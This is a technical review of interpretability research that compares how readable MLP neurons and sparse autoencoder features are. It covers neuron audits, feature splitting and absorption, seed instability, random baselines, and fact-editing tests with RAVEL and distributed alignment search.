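Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls each sign of a neuron, positive or negative, a pole. Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main role, often with minor related ones. About 7 percent have two related roles, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

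These percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The 90 percent would fall if weak responses counted as separate jobs and rise if only strong activations counted. In the small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of strong activations were not arbitrary mixtures. The tool sometimes reported unrelated jobs by mistake. For the Titanic neuron, these were often cases where "boat" was the next word, which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

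Most of the remaining mixtures follow a pattern that Cammarata calls recursive generalization. During training, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, even though the first and last patterns look unrelated. On this account, the patterns a neuron detects branched from one another, and someone who knows that history can describe the neuron.

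Explaining why several things share a neuron may be enough to understand the neuron, but it doesn't isolate a single concept. Someone who zeroes this neuron to remove "do it yourself" may also affect words that contain "iy", even if the connection between them makes sense. The Titanic neuron has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Counting poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, taken separately) also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If 90 percent of poles had a single role and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have a single role in 81 percent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9), and those two roles could still differ. This matters little for editing a model, because an editor can set only the positive or only the negative activations to zero, but it means the 90 percent figure is not comparable with the 2023 ratings of whole neurons.

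Cammarata suggests an explanation for those low ratings. In experiments with image models, neurons in smaller networks represented coarser concepts rather than mixtures of unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind. A language model with only 512 neurons should then have neurons for very coarse concepts. The neuron that responds to many non-English languages fits this explanation well, since it could be described as a neuron for foreign text.

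But the superposition hypothesis also predicts more mixing in a small network, so we can't use size alone to decide between the two explanations. We could distinguish them by checking whether the things that share a neuron are related. The neuron that Bricken and colleagues found for Korean text and HTTP requests is in the same 512-neuron layer, and it is hard to think of a coarse concept that covers both.

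The essay's strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which early researchers studied polysemantic units. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. If neurons had mixed concepts because the network had too few of them, these changes should not have helped so much. The essay also withdraws a famous example that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread its signal across dog neurons. No later neuron recovers the car signal from them. These findings weaken the historical case for superposition, but they come from an image network, not from the MLP neurons of a language model.

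### Strong activations and testable descriptions

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, tested this view more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. The neurons are the experts' hidden units.

Their first result was that zeroing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the chosen experts raised loss by 2.9 percent. This matters because the 2023 raters had to explain weak activations too. Neurons had most of their influence when their activation was above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. A rating that weights every part of the activation range equally therefore penalises neurons for a lot of activity that has little effect on the average prediction.

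An average can hide damage to a rare concept, so someone interested in a rare concept would still need to check the loss on it before ignoring the weak activations.

For their second result, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by these roles into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode, or several modes, one of which had nearly all the effect. This method defines polysemanticity differently from the 2023 ratings. If a neuron fires on two kinds of text for the same computational reason, a rater who reads the texts may count two concepts where this method counts one mode. Tigges and colleagues treat the similarity of the texts as secondary, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

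They then had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions. Given a description, a judge model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The descriptions are therefore informative, but random text is an easy comparison. Even "ships" would score well as a description of the Titanic neuron, because random passages are rarely about ships. Precision would also be low where strong firings are rare. If the neuron fires strongly in one passage in a hundred, and the judge is right 95 percent of the time on passages with and without a strong firing, only 16 percent of the passages it flags contain one.

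Simulating a neuron's activations from its description is a harder test. The researchers ablated a neuron, which damaged the model's predictions, and then replaced its strong activations, token by token, with simulated ones. This undid 73 percent of the damage that the best possible simulation could undo in their set-up, which may be less than the total damage. For example, if an ablation added 0.010 to the loss and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of it, 73 percent would be 0.0058. The measure still has a clear advantage over correlation because it gives most weight to the activations that the model uses most.

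The agents could also use a description to write text that made a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A vague description is unlikely to make this possible, so their success is good evidence that the description contains a real cause of the neuron's firing, although it may leave out other causes.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a more general concern, which is that all of these results depend on the texts. The post asks for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on the rare tokens that make models behave strangely, and on malicious prompts designed to get around safeguards. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail on exactly the inputs for which people most want an explanation. The same objection applies to SAE features, whose dictionaries and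 descriptions also come from particular collections of text.

### What a neuron contributes

A neuron in a one-layer model writes almost directly into the next-token scores, so its contribution is easy to read. In a deep model, later layers transform that contribution before it reaches the scores. Shone and Dunlap therefore use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this lens to find the concepts that a model is poised to put into words.

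A Jacobian is a table of gradients showing how each number in one vector changes when each number in another does. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many token positions to get one fixed linear map for each layer. Applying the map to a neuron's output vector w produces a ranking of words, and the words at the top describe what the neuron adds to the stream.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still fire in many unrelated contexts. The John neuron, for example, is polysemantic by the standard of the 2023 ratings, but it adds the same name in both of its contexts. A single word describes what this neuron contributes better than any list of triggers describes when it fires.

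The 1 percent figure is best treated as approximate. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions add very noisy gradients to the J-lens average, and that a version which discards most of these positions finds the concepts behind a model's reasoning more reliably. The J-lens also describes contributions in words, so it is less suited to neurons that regulate something like confidence. Finally, Avrahamy and colleagues extracted vocabulary channels from individual weight vectors, and their results suggest that an output vector can contain several groups of words. Both results can be right, since the groups may be related or all but one may be weak, but a readout that highlights the strongest words would tend to miss the other groups.

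Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons' outputs keep their meaning from layer to layer. They moved outputs to other layers and found that a given output meant roughly the same thing across most of the model. This answers an older objection that each layer might encode the same concept differently, making it impossible to relate neurons across layers.

Their third finding is that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the authors conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. If the neurons behind "Paris is the capital of France" represent things like France and capital cities, each is easy to understand, but each is probably also used for facts about Lyon or Madrid. Interpretable neurons therefore don't guarantee that someone can edit one fact without affecting others. In a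 companion post, the same authors try using neurons as detectors and for steering.

### More neurons per token, and help from the router

All of Goodfire's sparsity figures come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extended the measurement to 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion parameters, 17 with dense MLP layers and six with mixture-of-experts layers. For each model, it measured how many neurons had to stay on per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9 percent limit.

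Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in every dense family:

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
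| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The result shows that "sparse" is a relative term. A complete account of how Gemma 3 27B processes one token would have to cover about 286,000 neurons, and traces of a concept could remain in that many more places after an edit. The result doesn't show that individual neurons get harder to interpret, since a larger model may use more knowledge to process each token while each neuron still does one clear thing.

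The figure for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons one counts. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router chooses, or 7.8 percent. They did not change the shared expert, which processes every token. When the shared expert is included, inneratom-ai calculates that their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together needs 12 percent, which is still sparse.

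In mixture-of-experts models, it is unclear how much of a neuron's apparent clarity comes from the router. A neuron in an expert that receives only LaTeX code can't respond to French, because French never reaches it. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) applied sparse probing to 12 models and 58 concepts and found that a single expert neuron often identified a concept almost perfectly, while single neurons in dense models performed poorly. Neurons were cleaner in models that used a smaller fraction of their experts on each token. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since a mixture-of-experts model with 1 billion active parameters beat a 7-billion-parameter dense model from the same family.

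Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, and they acknowledge that the router had already acted as a coarse filter. This filtering can affect the scores regardless of how interpretable the neurons are. On a balanced set of examples, a probe that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.67. If the router passes on nine positive examples for every negative one, and the set is not rebalanced, the same probe has an F1 of 0.95. The study also took the best expert in the best layer for each concept, which gives a model with many experts more chances to score well.

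inneratom-ai tried to separate the contributions of router and neuron. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons' strongest activations fell on few distinct tokens, but only among the tokens that the router had sent them. Sorting the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the clarity in those two models therefore came from the sorting. The study has not yet made this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the identity of the token, so the result may be different there.

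For editing, it may not matter where the clarity comes from, because the router is part of the model and zeroing an expert neuron affects only the tokens that reach it. The objection matters more for generalising, because we can infer little about neurons in a dense model from clean neurons behind a router. It doesn't apply to Cammarata's 90 percent estimate, since Qwen3-32B is a dense model. But that estimate rests on one team's judgements of what counts as a job, and inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test it.

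### Where superposition could be

If most neurons are clean, the superposition hypothesis needs revising, but not necessarily discarding. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that models compress concepts in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. The claim applies to well-trained models near full capacity, since a model with spare capacity doesn't need to compress concepts anywhere.

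Linsefors's simplest reason is that the residual stream needs compression much more than an MLP layer does. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and all 458,752 neurons in the model's 32 layers write into it, 112 for each coordinate. Their output vectors can't all be at right angles to one another. Each MLP layer has 14,336 neurons for its own work alone, so no comparable bottleneck forces concepts to share neurons within it.

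Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. A rough calculation shows how noise arises in the stream. Two random directions of length one in d dimensions have an average overlap of zero, with a typical size of 1/√d. If k other concepts are active at strength 1, the unwanted part of any reading has a typical size of

√(k/d)

With 100 active concepts and 4,096 dimensions, the noise in a reading is typically about 0.16. A neuron whose gate opens only for readings well above that can filter out most of the noise and still respond to its own concept. But if each concept were spread across many neurons, each neuron would receive only a weak signal, and a threshold that blocked the noise would block much of the signal too. The model could add machinery to correct the errors, but Linsefors thinks this would probably use more resources than it saved.

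The remaining reason is that VPD, a method that splits a model's weights into separately active parts, found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons. One would expect the opposite if the layers performed more computations than they had neurons. This evidence is weaker than the argument about capacity, because decomposition methods can miss or merge parts.

Each neuron can stand for a single attribute even though language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, because several neurons can represent a fact together. For example, ten neurons for ten attributes can represent 120 different facts if each fact uses three of them. This matches what Shone and Dunlap found when they tried to make models get facts wrong.

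A few months before Shone and Dunlap's study, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) described the neuron basis as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, with each activation contributing to several parts of the computation depending on context. Like the 2023 ratings, their experiments use a one-layer model, so some of the disagreement may come from differences in the models studied. Both sides agree about the residual stream. Turner and colleagues point out that even a perfect dictionary of features would have to read and write through it, so unrelated features can still appear to be connected.

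### The missing comparison

The 2026 results show that neurons in large models are much easier to interpret than the median score of 0 suggested. They don't show that neurons are as easy to interpret as SAE features, because nobody has reported SAE scores on the same tests. For SAE features in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it is unknown how accurately a judge could use agent-written descriptions to detect when they fire, or whether simulation would recover more or less than 73 percent of the damage. There is also no SAE figure to compare with the 1 percent for unrelated contributions.

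Features have scored higher than neurons on firing in studies that scored both. These studies include automated scores from 2025, which *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites as a main reason the field still prefers learned dictionaries. The only direct comparison on contribution is the 74 to 58 percent result from a one-layer model, and it penalised neurons whose output differs from their trigger. Arora and colleagues gave neurons and SAE features the same test and found that circuits of neurons were as sparse as circuits of features, but that test measures how few units are needed, not how well anyone can describe them.

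Neurons and learned units also differ less sharply than the ratings suggest. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examines transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to compute an MLP layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. Some entries in their dictionaries closely match a single neuron in what they detect, what they add to the layer's output and when they are active, so in those cases training a second network recovered a unit the model already had.

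## Does a sparse autoencoder feature capture a whole concept and nothing else?

A feature can have a clear description and still be a poor target for an edit. Ablating one feature removes one concept only if the feature is active whenever the concept is present, represents all of it, and represents nothing else. SAEs are instead trained to reconstruct the model's activations from as few active features as possible, and the features that do this best often don't match the concepts a person would name.

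### Splitting

Splitting occurs when a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for punctuation, while a larger one has room for separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Each specific feature's direction can include what all punctuation has in common. Representing a comma then takes one active feature instead of two, so training favours dropping the general feature.

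Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case of feature splitting in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, where one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with an uppercase "L". They measured splitting by adding features to a sparse probe one at a time and counting a split whenever the extra feature raised F1 by more than 0.03. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this kind of test to a BatchTopK SAE, a common design that keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens. The SAE had 65,536 features, with about 40 active on each token, and used an average of three features per letter.

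Ablating only the lowercase feature would leave the model's representation of uppercase "L" words intact. This is fairly easy to fix, because one can easily find the separate features and ablate them together. The punctuation example is harder to fix because no remaining feature represents punctuation alone, and ablating the three specific features also removes the information that distinguishes a comma from a full stop.

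### Absorption

In absorption, the general feature survives but has holes in it. Let p be a direction for "starts with S" and q a direction for the word "short", both of length one and at right angles. The token "short" always has both, so its vector is p + q. An SAE can describe it in two ways:

- The features have directions p and q, and both fire with activation 1, for a total of 2.
- The "short" feature has direction p + q and fires alone, for a total of 1.

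Both descriptions are exact, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty. To use it, the SAE must prevent the "starts with S" feature from activating on "short", which it can do by giving that feature the encoder weights p − q. The feature's activation is then (p − q) · (p + q) = 0 on "short" and still 1 on other S words.

Chanin and colleagues prove that every step towards the second description lowers the loss. If the "short" feature takes over a fraction δ of p, the average sparsity cost is

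a(2 − δ) + b

where a is the share of tokens that have both concepts and b the share that have only the general one. The reconstruction stays perfect throughout, so training pushes δ towards 1. Their proof lets the combined direction grow longer than one. If all directions must have length one, the combined feature needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, which is still cheaper than 2.

Small SAEs trained on artificial data behaved as the proof predicts. When four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When a specific concept occurred only together with a general one, the general concept's feature did not fire if the specific concept was present. When the specific concept came with the general one 95 percent of the time, the general feature was still weakened, firing on the pair at 0.67 instead of 1.

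The same thing happens in real models. One Gemma 2 2B feature appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". A feature for variants of "short" fires instead. Its direction overlaps with the first-letter direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes about as much first-letter information. Ablating it made the model worse at identifying the first letter of "short". When Chanin and colleagues first removed the first-letter component from the feature's direction, the ablation no longer had a significant effect, which is good evidence that this component was responsible.

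They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their absorption rate is the share of tokens that a linear probe classifies correctly but on which a specific feature has taken over from the general one. Bussmann and colleagues report a rate of 0.49 for their BatchTopK SAE. The original measure probably underestimates the problem, because it ignores cases where the general feature fires weakly or several features take over together. It also relies on ablation, which stops working in later layers once attention has moved the letter information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, replaces ablation with overlaps with the probe direction, so its measure also works in later layers.

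Absorption makes ablation remove too little in some cases and too much in others. Ablating the "starts with S" feature leaves the first-letter information for "short" in place, while ablating the "short" feature also removes that information. Bussmann and colleagues show the same pattern for gender in a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-feature SAE had a feature that fired on "she", "girl" and female names. In a 1,000-feature SAE, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own feature. Ablating the general feature to remove gender would therefore leave the gender information for "Lily" in place, and you couldn't tell this from the feature's strongest examples.

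### Features made of other features

Sparsity also favours merging independent concepts into a single feature. With three colours and three shapes, six features can describe every coloured shape, but two must fire for each one. If the dictionary instead has nine features, one for each combination, only one has to fire. Removing "blue" with the larger dictionary would require ablating the features for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, and each ablation would also remove a shape.

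Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" reconstructed each of 49,152 directions from a GPT-2 SAE using about four of its own 2,304 directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. As a check, GPT-4o-mini was given descriptions of a feature's parts and picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

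The meta-SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, so the named parts do not fully account for a feature. The meta-SAE is also trained to use few parts for each feature, and these may not be the parts the language model uses. The result still matters for editing. The Einstein feature fires mainly on text about Einstein, so ablating it should do little harm elsewhere. But ablation may weaken everything the model represents about him at once, so it would be a bad way to remove only his nationality. Steering is riskier because adding the feature's direction on unrelated text could also push the model towards science or Germany.

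A smaller SAE avoids some of these combinations but misses other concepts. Leask and colleagues tested this by "stitching", which means inserting features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. The reconstruction improves if a feature adds new information and gets worse if it duplicates what the smaller SAE already represents. Features without a close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no close match in an SAE half the size.

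One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the rise in the larger SAE. The smaller SAE has no feature for this phrase that someone could ablate. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a complete list of indivisible units, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

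### Different seeds, different dictionaries

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features across seeds. SAEs that keep the K largest activations were less stable across seeds than those trained with the older sparsity penalty.

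*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the stable features, which recur across runs, carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones have little effect individually and respond mostly to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, however, they occupy much the same subspaces from one run to the next, so some of the disagreement seems to arise because different runs divide the same region along different axes.

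Suppose a concept lies along the first axis of a plane. If a training run produces features along the two axes, ablating the first feature removes the concept. Another run might produce features that point 45 degrees to either side of the concept. Both would fire on it, and together they would reconstruct it exactly. Ablating one of them would change (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), which removes half of the concept and disturbs whatever lies along the second axis.

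An ablation result from one SAE may therefore depend on the training seed, so it should be repeated with an SAE trained from a different seed. For unstable features, ablating the shared subspace may be more reliable than ablating any single direction, although it will remove more. Neurons don't have this problem within a given model, since everyone studying it works with the same ones.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

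Researchers often measure the damage from replacing activations with an SAE's output by the share of loss recovered:

(loss with ablation − loss with SAE) / (loss with ablation − original loss)

"Ablation" here means replacing the whole vector with zeros or with its average. Leask and colleagues report a score of 0.942 for their 1,536-feature SAE against zeros and 0.915 against the average, so the score depends on the baseline. Both scores look high because ablation raises the loss so much. If the original loss were 3.5 and zeroing the vector raised it to 11.5, a score of 0.942 would mean a loss of about 3.96, which is 13 percent above the original even with no features edited.

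*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* found that replacing the simple encoder with a slower search for feature activations only slightly reduced the nonlinear part of the error, which no linear function of the original vector can predict. That part also caused its proportional share of the rise in loss, so it isn't harmless noise.

The missing part is especially likely to contain rare concepts. If the dictionary leaves out a concept of strength 1 that appears on one token in 100,000, the average squared error rises by at most 0.00001, so training puts little pressure on the dictionary to include it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four SAE designs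 each explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them among the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps exactly K activations per example, recovered 43 percent.

This test is harder than a real model in one respect, because its concepts interfere with each other more. By the estimate √(k/d), interference is about 0.45 for 20 concepts in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.26 for 160 concepts in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. Even so, when all directions were equally common, the fourth design recovered 99.9 percent of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200 at a similarity above 0.8. Real concepts, however, are correlated, which Korznikov and colleagues expect to make recovery harder.

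Keeping the error term during an edit, as Chanin and colleagues did, prevents the general damage. But concepts without a feature then remain in the error term, and absorbed concepts remain in other features. When an ablation has little effect on the target, it is useful to check whether a probe can still detect the concept in the edited vector.

### Random baselines

If SAE training discovers the model's own concepts, a fully trained SAE should do much better than one with some parts kept random. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B by training three restricted versions. The first fixed the feature directions at random values and learned only when each feature should fire. The second fixed the encoder weights at random values and learned the feature directions and activation thresholds. The third, called "soft-frozen", let the feature directions move but kept each one's cosine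 similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher.

The soft-frozen version almost matched full training. It scored 0.88 against 0.90 when a language model used descriptions to judge which texts would activate a feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts about cities. However, training could still move this baseline's features far from their random starting directions. A feature can have a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction at right angles to that start, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

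The fully frozen versions are a better test, and their results are mixed. With random directions, the share of variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell to about 0.6. But the best single feature for predicting a label was equally accurate with random and trained directions, at 0.70 in one comparison. Even with random encoder weights, the accuracy was 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will match a concept by luck. Roughly 30 percent of the features with random encoder weights also had interpretability scores above 0.7.

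Training an SAE helps, but a readable description or a good probe score is weak evidence that it has found a unit the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests, not a verdict against SAEs. An ablation study could use their baselines as a control by checking whether ablating the best feature from a frozen SAE removes the concept as cleanly as ablating one from a fully trained SAE.

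### What features do downstream

Ablating a feature subtracts the same direction from the model's activations every time, but the effect on later layers may depend on the rest of the text. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, measured how much the effect varies. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed, compared with the model running on the SAE's reconstruction.

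They selected features for editing a city's country and kept those with enough measurable effects. The changes followed one consistent direction for very few of them:

| SAE design | Features tested | One consistent direction | Some other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 30.3% |

A feature can represent the right concept even if its effect on the output varies between contexts. For example, removing a "France" feature should lower the score of the word "France" in one sentence and "French" in another. For ablation, this variation is mainly a reason to test an edit in many contexts. It is a bigger problem for steering, where people often assume that a direction will push the output the same way each time. Neurons may well have this problem too, because their outputs pass through the same later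 layers.

Other features seem to support operations instead of concepts. In one task, the prompt paired sets of words with arbitrary labels, and the model had to give the right label. Ablating nine TopK features together cut accuracy from 100 to 18 percent, while ablating nine others with similar activity left it at 94 percent on average. Some of the nine were also consistently active when the model copied a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing them to suppress one behaviour would probably harm others, which could not be predicted from a list of the topics that activate them.

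Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predicted features' effects from the weights alone. They multiplied each feature's direction by the matrix that scores next tokens, then checked whether the ten most promoted tokens were similar in spelling and meaning, and whether the effect was concentrated on a few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models passed, though that share depends on cut-offs that they set at the median of one layer. Features that passed did have larger effects when ablated. Removing one changed the score of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer and model, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features of similar strength that failed.

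In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no early-layer features passed, but many had encoder weights that matched a coherent set of input tokens. Such a feature can detect a word well without directly promoting any particular word, so it may be a poor target for an edit, as is also true of neurons.

### Matryoshka SAEs and other newer designs

Bussmann and colleagues try to reduce splitting and absorption by changing the training loss. Their Matryoshka SAE contains several nested dictionaries. The first 2,048 features must reconstruct the activations on their own, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimizes the sum of the errors from these reconstructions.

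If the "starts with S" feature is in the smallest dictionary and the "short" feature is only in a larger one, training now penalizes the "starts with S" feature for not firing on "short", because the small dictionary would lose the first letter and its reconstruction error would rise. In the comparison on Gemma 2 2B, the absorption rate fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and the number of features per letter fell from three to one. The drawbacks were small. The SAE explained 70 percent of the variance instead of 72, and training took about 50 percent longer.

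This is strong evidence that much of the absorption in ordinary SAEs comes from the training objective rather than the language model. Absorption can still occur between two features that enter at the same level, because the objective still rewards it there. Matryoshka training also doesn't guarantee that the same features reappear in another run or at another sparsity level, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. The Matryoshka features that Hoang and colleagues tested rarely had one consistent effect.

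Identifying a word's first letter is still the standard test for newer designs. *Tree SAE* (2026), which learns features in a hierarchy, uses it to measure splitting and absorption. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of related concepts, which are closer to what most people want to edit. A low absorption rate on spelling is encouraging, but someone who wants to remove a nationality or a personality trait should test directly for cases of that concept that the feature misses.

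### Using SAEs to discover concepts

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs differently, arguing that they are most useful when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. They accept that simpler methods have usually done better at detecting or steering a concept already named. But unlike those methods, an SAE can produce a list of candidate concepts, which helps when a researcher wants to know what makes people click on headlines, or what a model represents while it writes a poem. In one case, after a model had finished the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the second line began. Further interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme.

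Imperfect features do less harm in this kind of work. Once a feature has suggested a concept, researchers can label the texts for that concept directly and test the hypothesis without using the feature again. The labels will also reveal any instances the feature missed. Researchers can catch wrong suggestions this way, but a rare concept that the dictionary has no feature for will never be suggested.

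The argument is persuasive for discovery, but it doesn't show that a feature is safer to ablate. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers consider known concepts the more important problem. The evidence they cite for using SAEs to generate hypotheses compares SAEs with text embeddings, topic models, word counts and prompting, but not with MLP neurons. Neurons with automatic descriptions can also supply a list of candidate concepts.

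## Which method can change one fact and leave related facts alone?

The most controlled editing tests use facts about cities. An experimenter tries to change one attribute of a city, such as its language, and checks whether the others, such as its country and continent, stay the same. In these tests, directions trained on labelled examples separate the attributes best, while SAE features do about as well as the raw coordinates of the residual stream, or slightly worse. A study that compared features with MLP neurons found that editing features removed facts much more strongly, but it did not test whether other facts about the same subject changed.

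### Giving Paris the country of Toronto

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the standard data set for this kind of test. The name stands for Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models. The data set covers 3,552 cities with six attributes each, along with Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations.

The test is an interchange intervention, which copies part of the model's internal state from one input into its run on another. To give Paris the country of Toronto, one would:

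1. Run the model on "Toronto is a large city" and record the residual stream at the last token of the city's name, after some layer.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and pause at the same layer, at the last token of "Paris".
3. Replace the part of the Paris vector that supposedly carries the country with the same part of the Toronto vector, and let the model finish. It should answer "Canada".
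4. Make the same replacement in a run on "Paris is on the continent of". The model should still answer "Europe".

This is a stricter test of a unit than ablation. Almost any damage to the vector could stop a model from placing Paris in France, but the model will output "Canada" only if the copied part encodes the country. The copied values come from a real run, so each unit's value is one that occurs in normal use, although the combination of values from two cities may still be unusual.

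In RAVEL, an edit to Paris's country counts as a failure if it also changes the model's answer for the continent to North America, because the aim is to find a part of the vector that encodes only the country.

### Cause, isolation and their average

RAVEL gives each edit three scores:

- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the model gives the other city's value.
- Isolation is the share of prompts about the remaining attributes on which the answer stays the same, averaged over those attributes.
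- Disentangle = (cause + isolation) / 2

Suppose we edit the country and ask 100 questions about each attribute. The model gives the new country 80 times, keeps the old continent 90 times and keeps the old language 50 times. The cause score is 0.8, the isolation score is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, and the disentangle score is their average, 0.75.

A score of 0.75 is only about halfway between no separation and perfect separation, because an edit can score 0.5 without separating the facts at all. The score is the average of a cause score and an isolation score, which are 0 and 1 for an edit that does nothing, and 1 and 0 for an edit that swaps the cities completely.

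An edit that does nothing scores higher when the paired cities share values. If half of the city pairs are on the same continent, this edit still produces the correct continent half the time, and its average rises to 0.75.

### Distributed alignment search

These tests use distributed alignment search (DAS) as the upper reference. DAS uses supervision to learn one or more directions for each attribute. A concept may not lie along any coordinate of the residual stream, so DAS rotates the vector into new coordinates, replaces the first k with those from the other run, and rotates back. The rotation starts out random, and training adjusts it to make the known right answer for each training pair more likely.

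With a single direction u of length one, the edit is

h* = h_Paris + (u · h_Toronto − u · h_Paris) u

In a made-up case with two coordinates, the country lies along u = (0.6, 0.8) and the continent lies along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6).

| Vector | Country reading | Continent reading |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, (−1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Toronto, (1, 3) | 3 | 1 |
| Paris with Toronto's reading along u, (0.2, 3.6) | 3 | 2 |
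| Paris with Toronto's first coordinate, (1, 2) | 2.2 | 0.4 |
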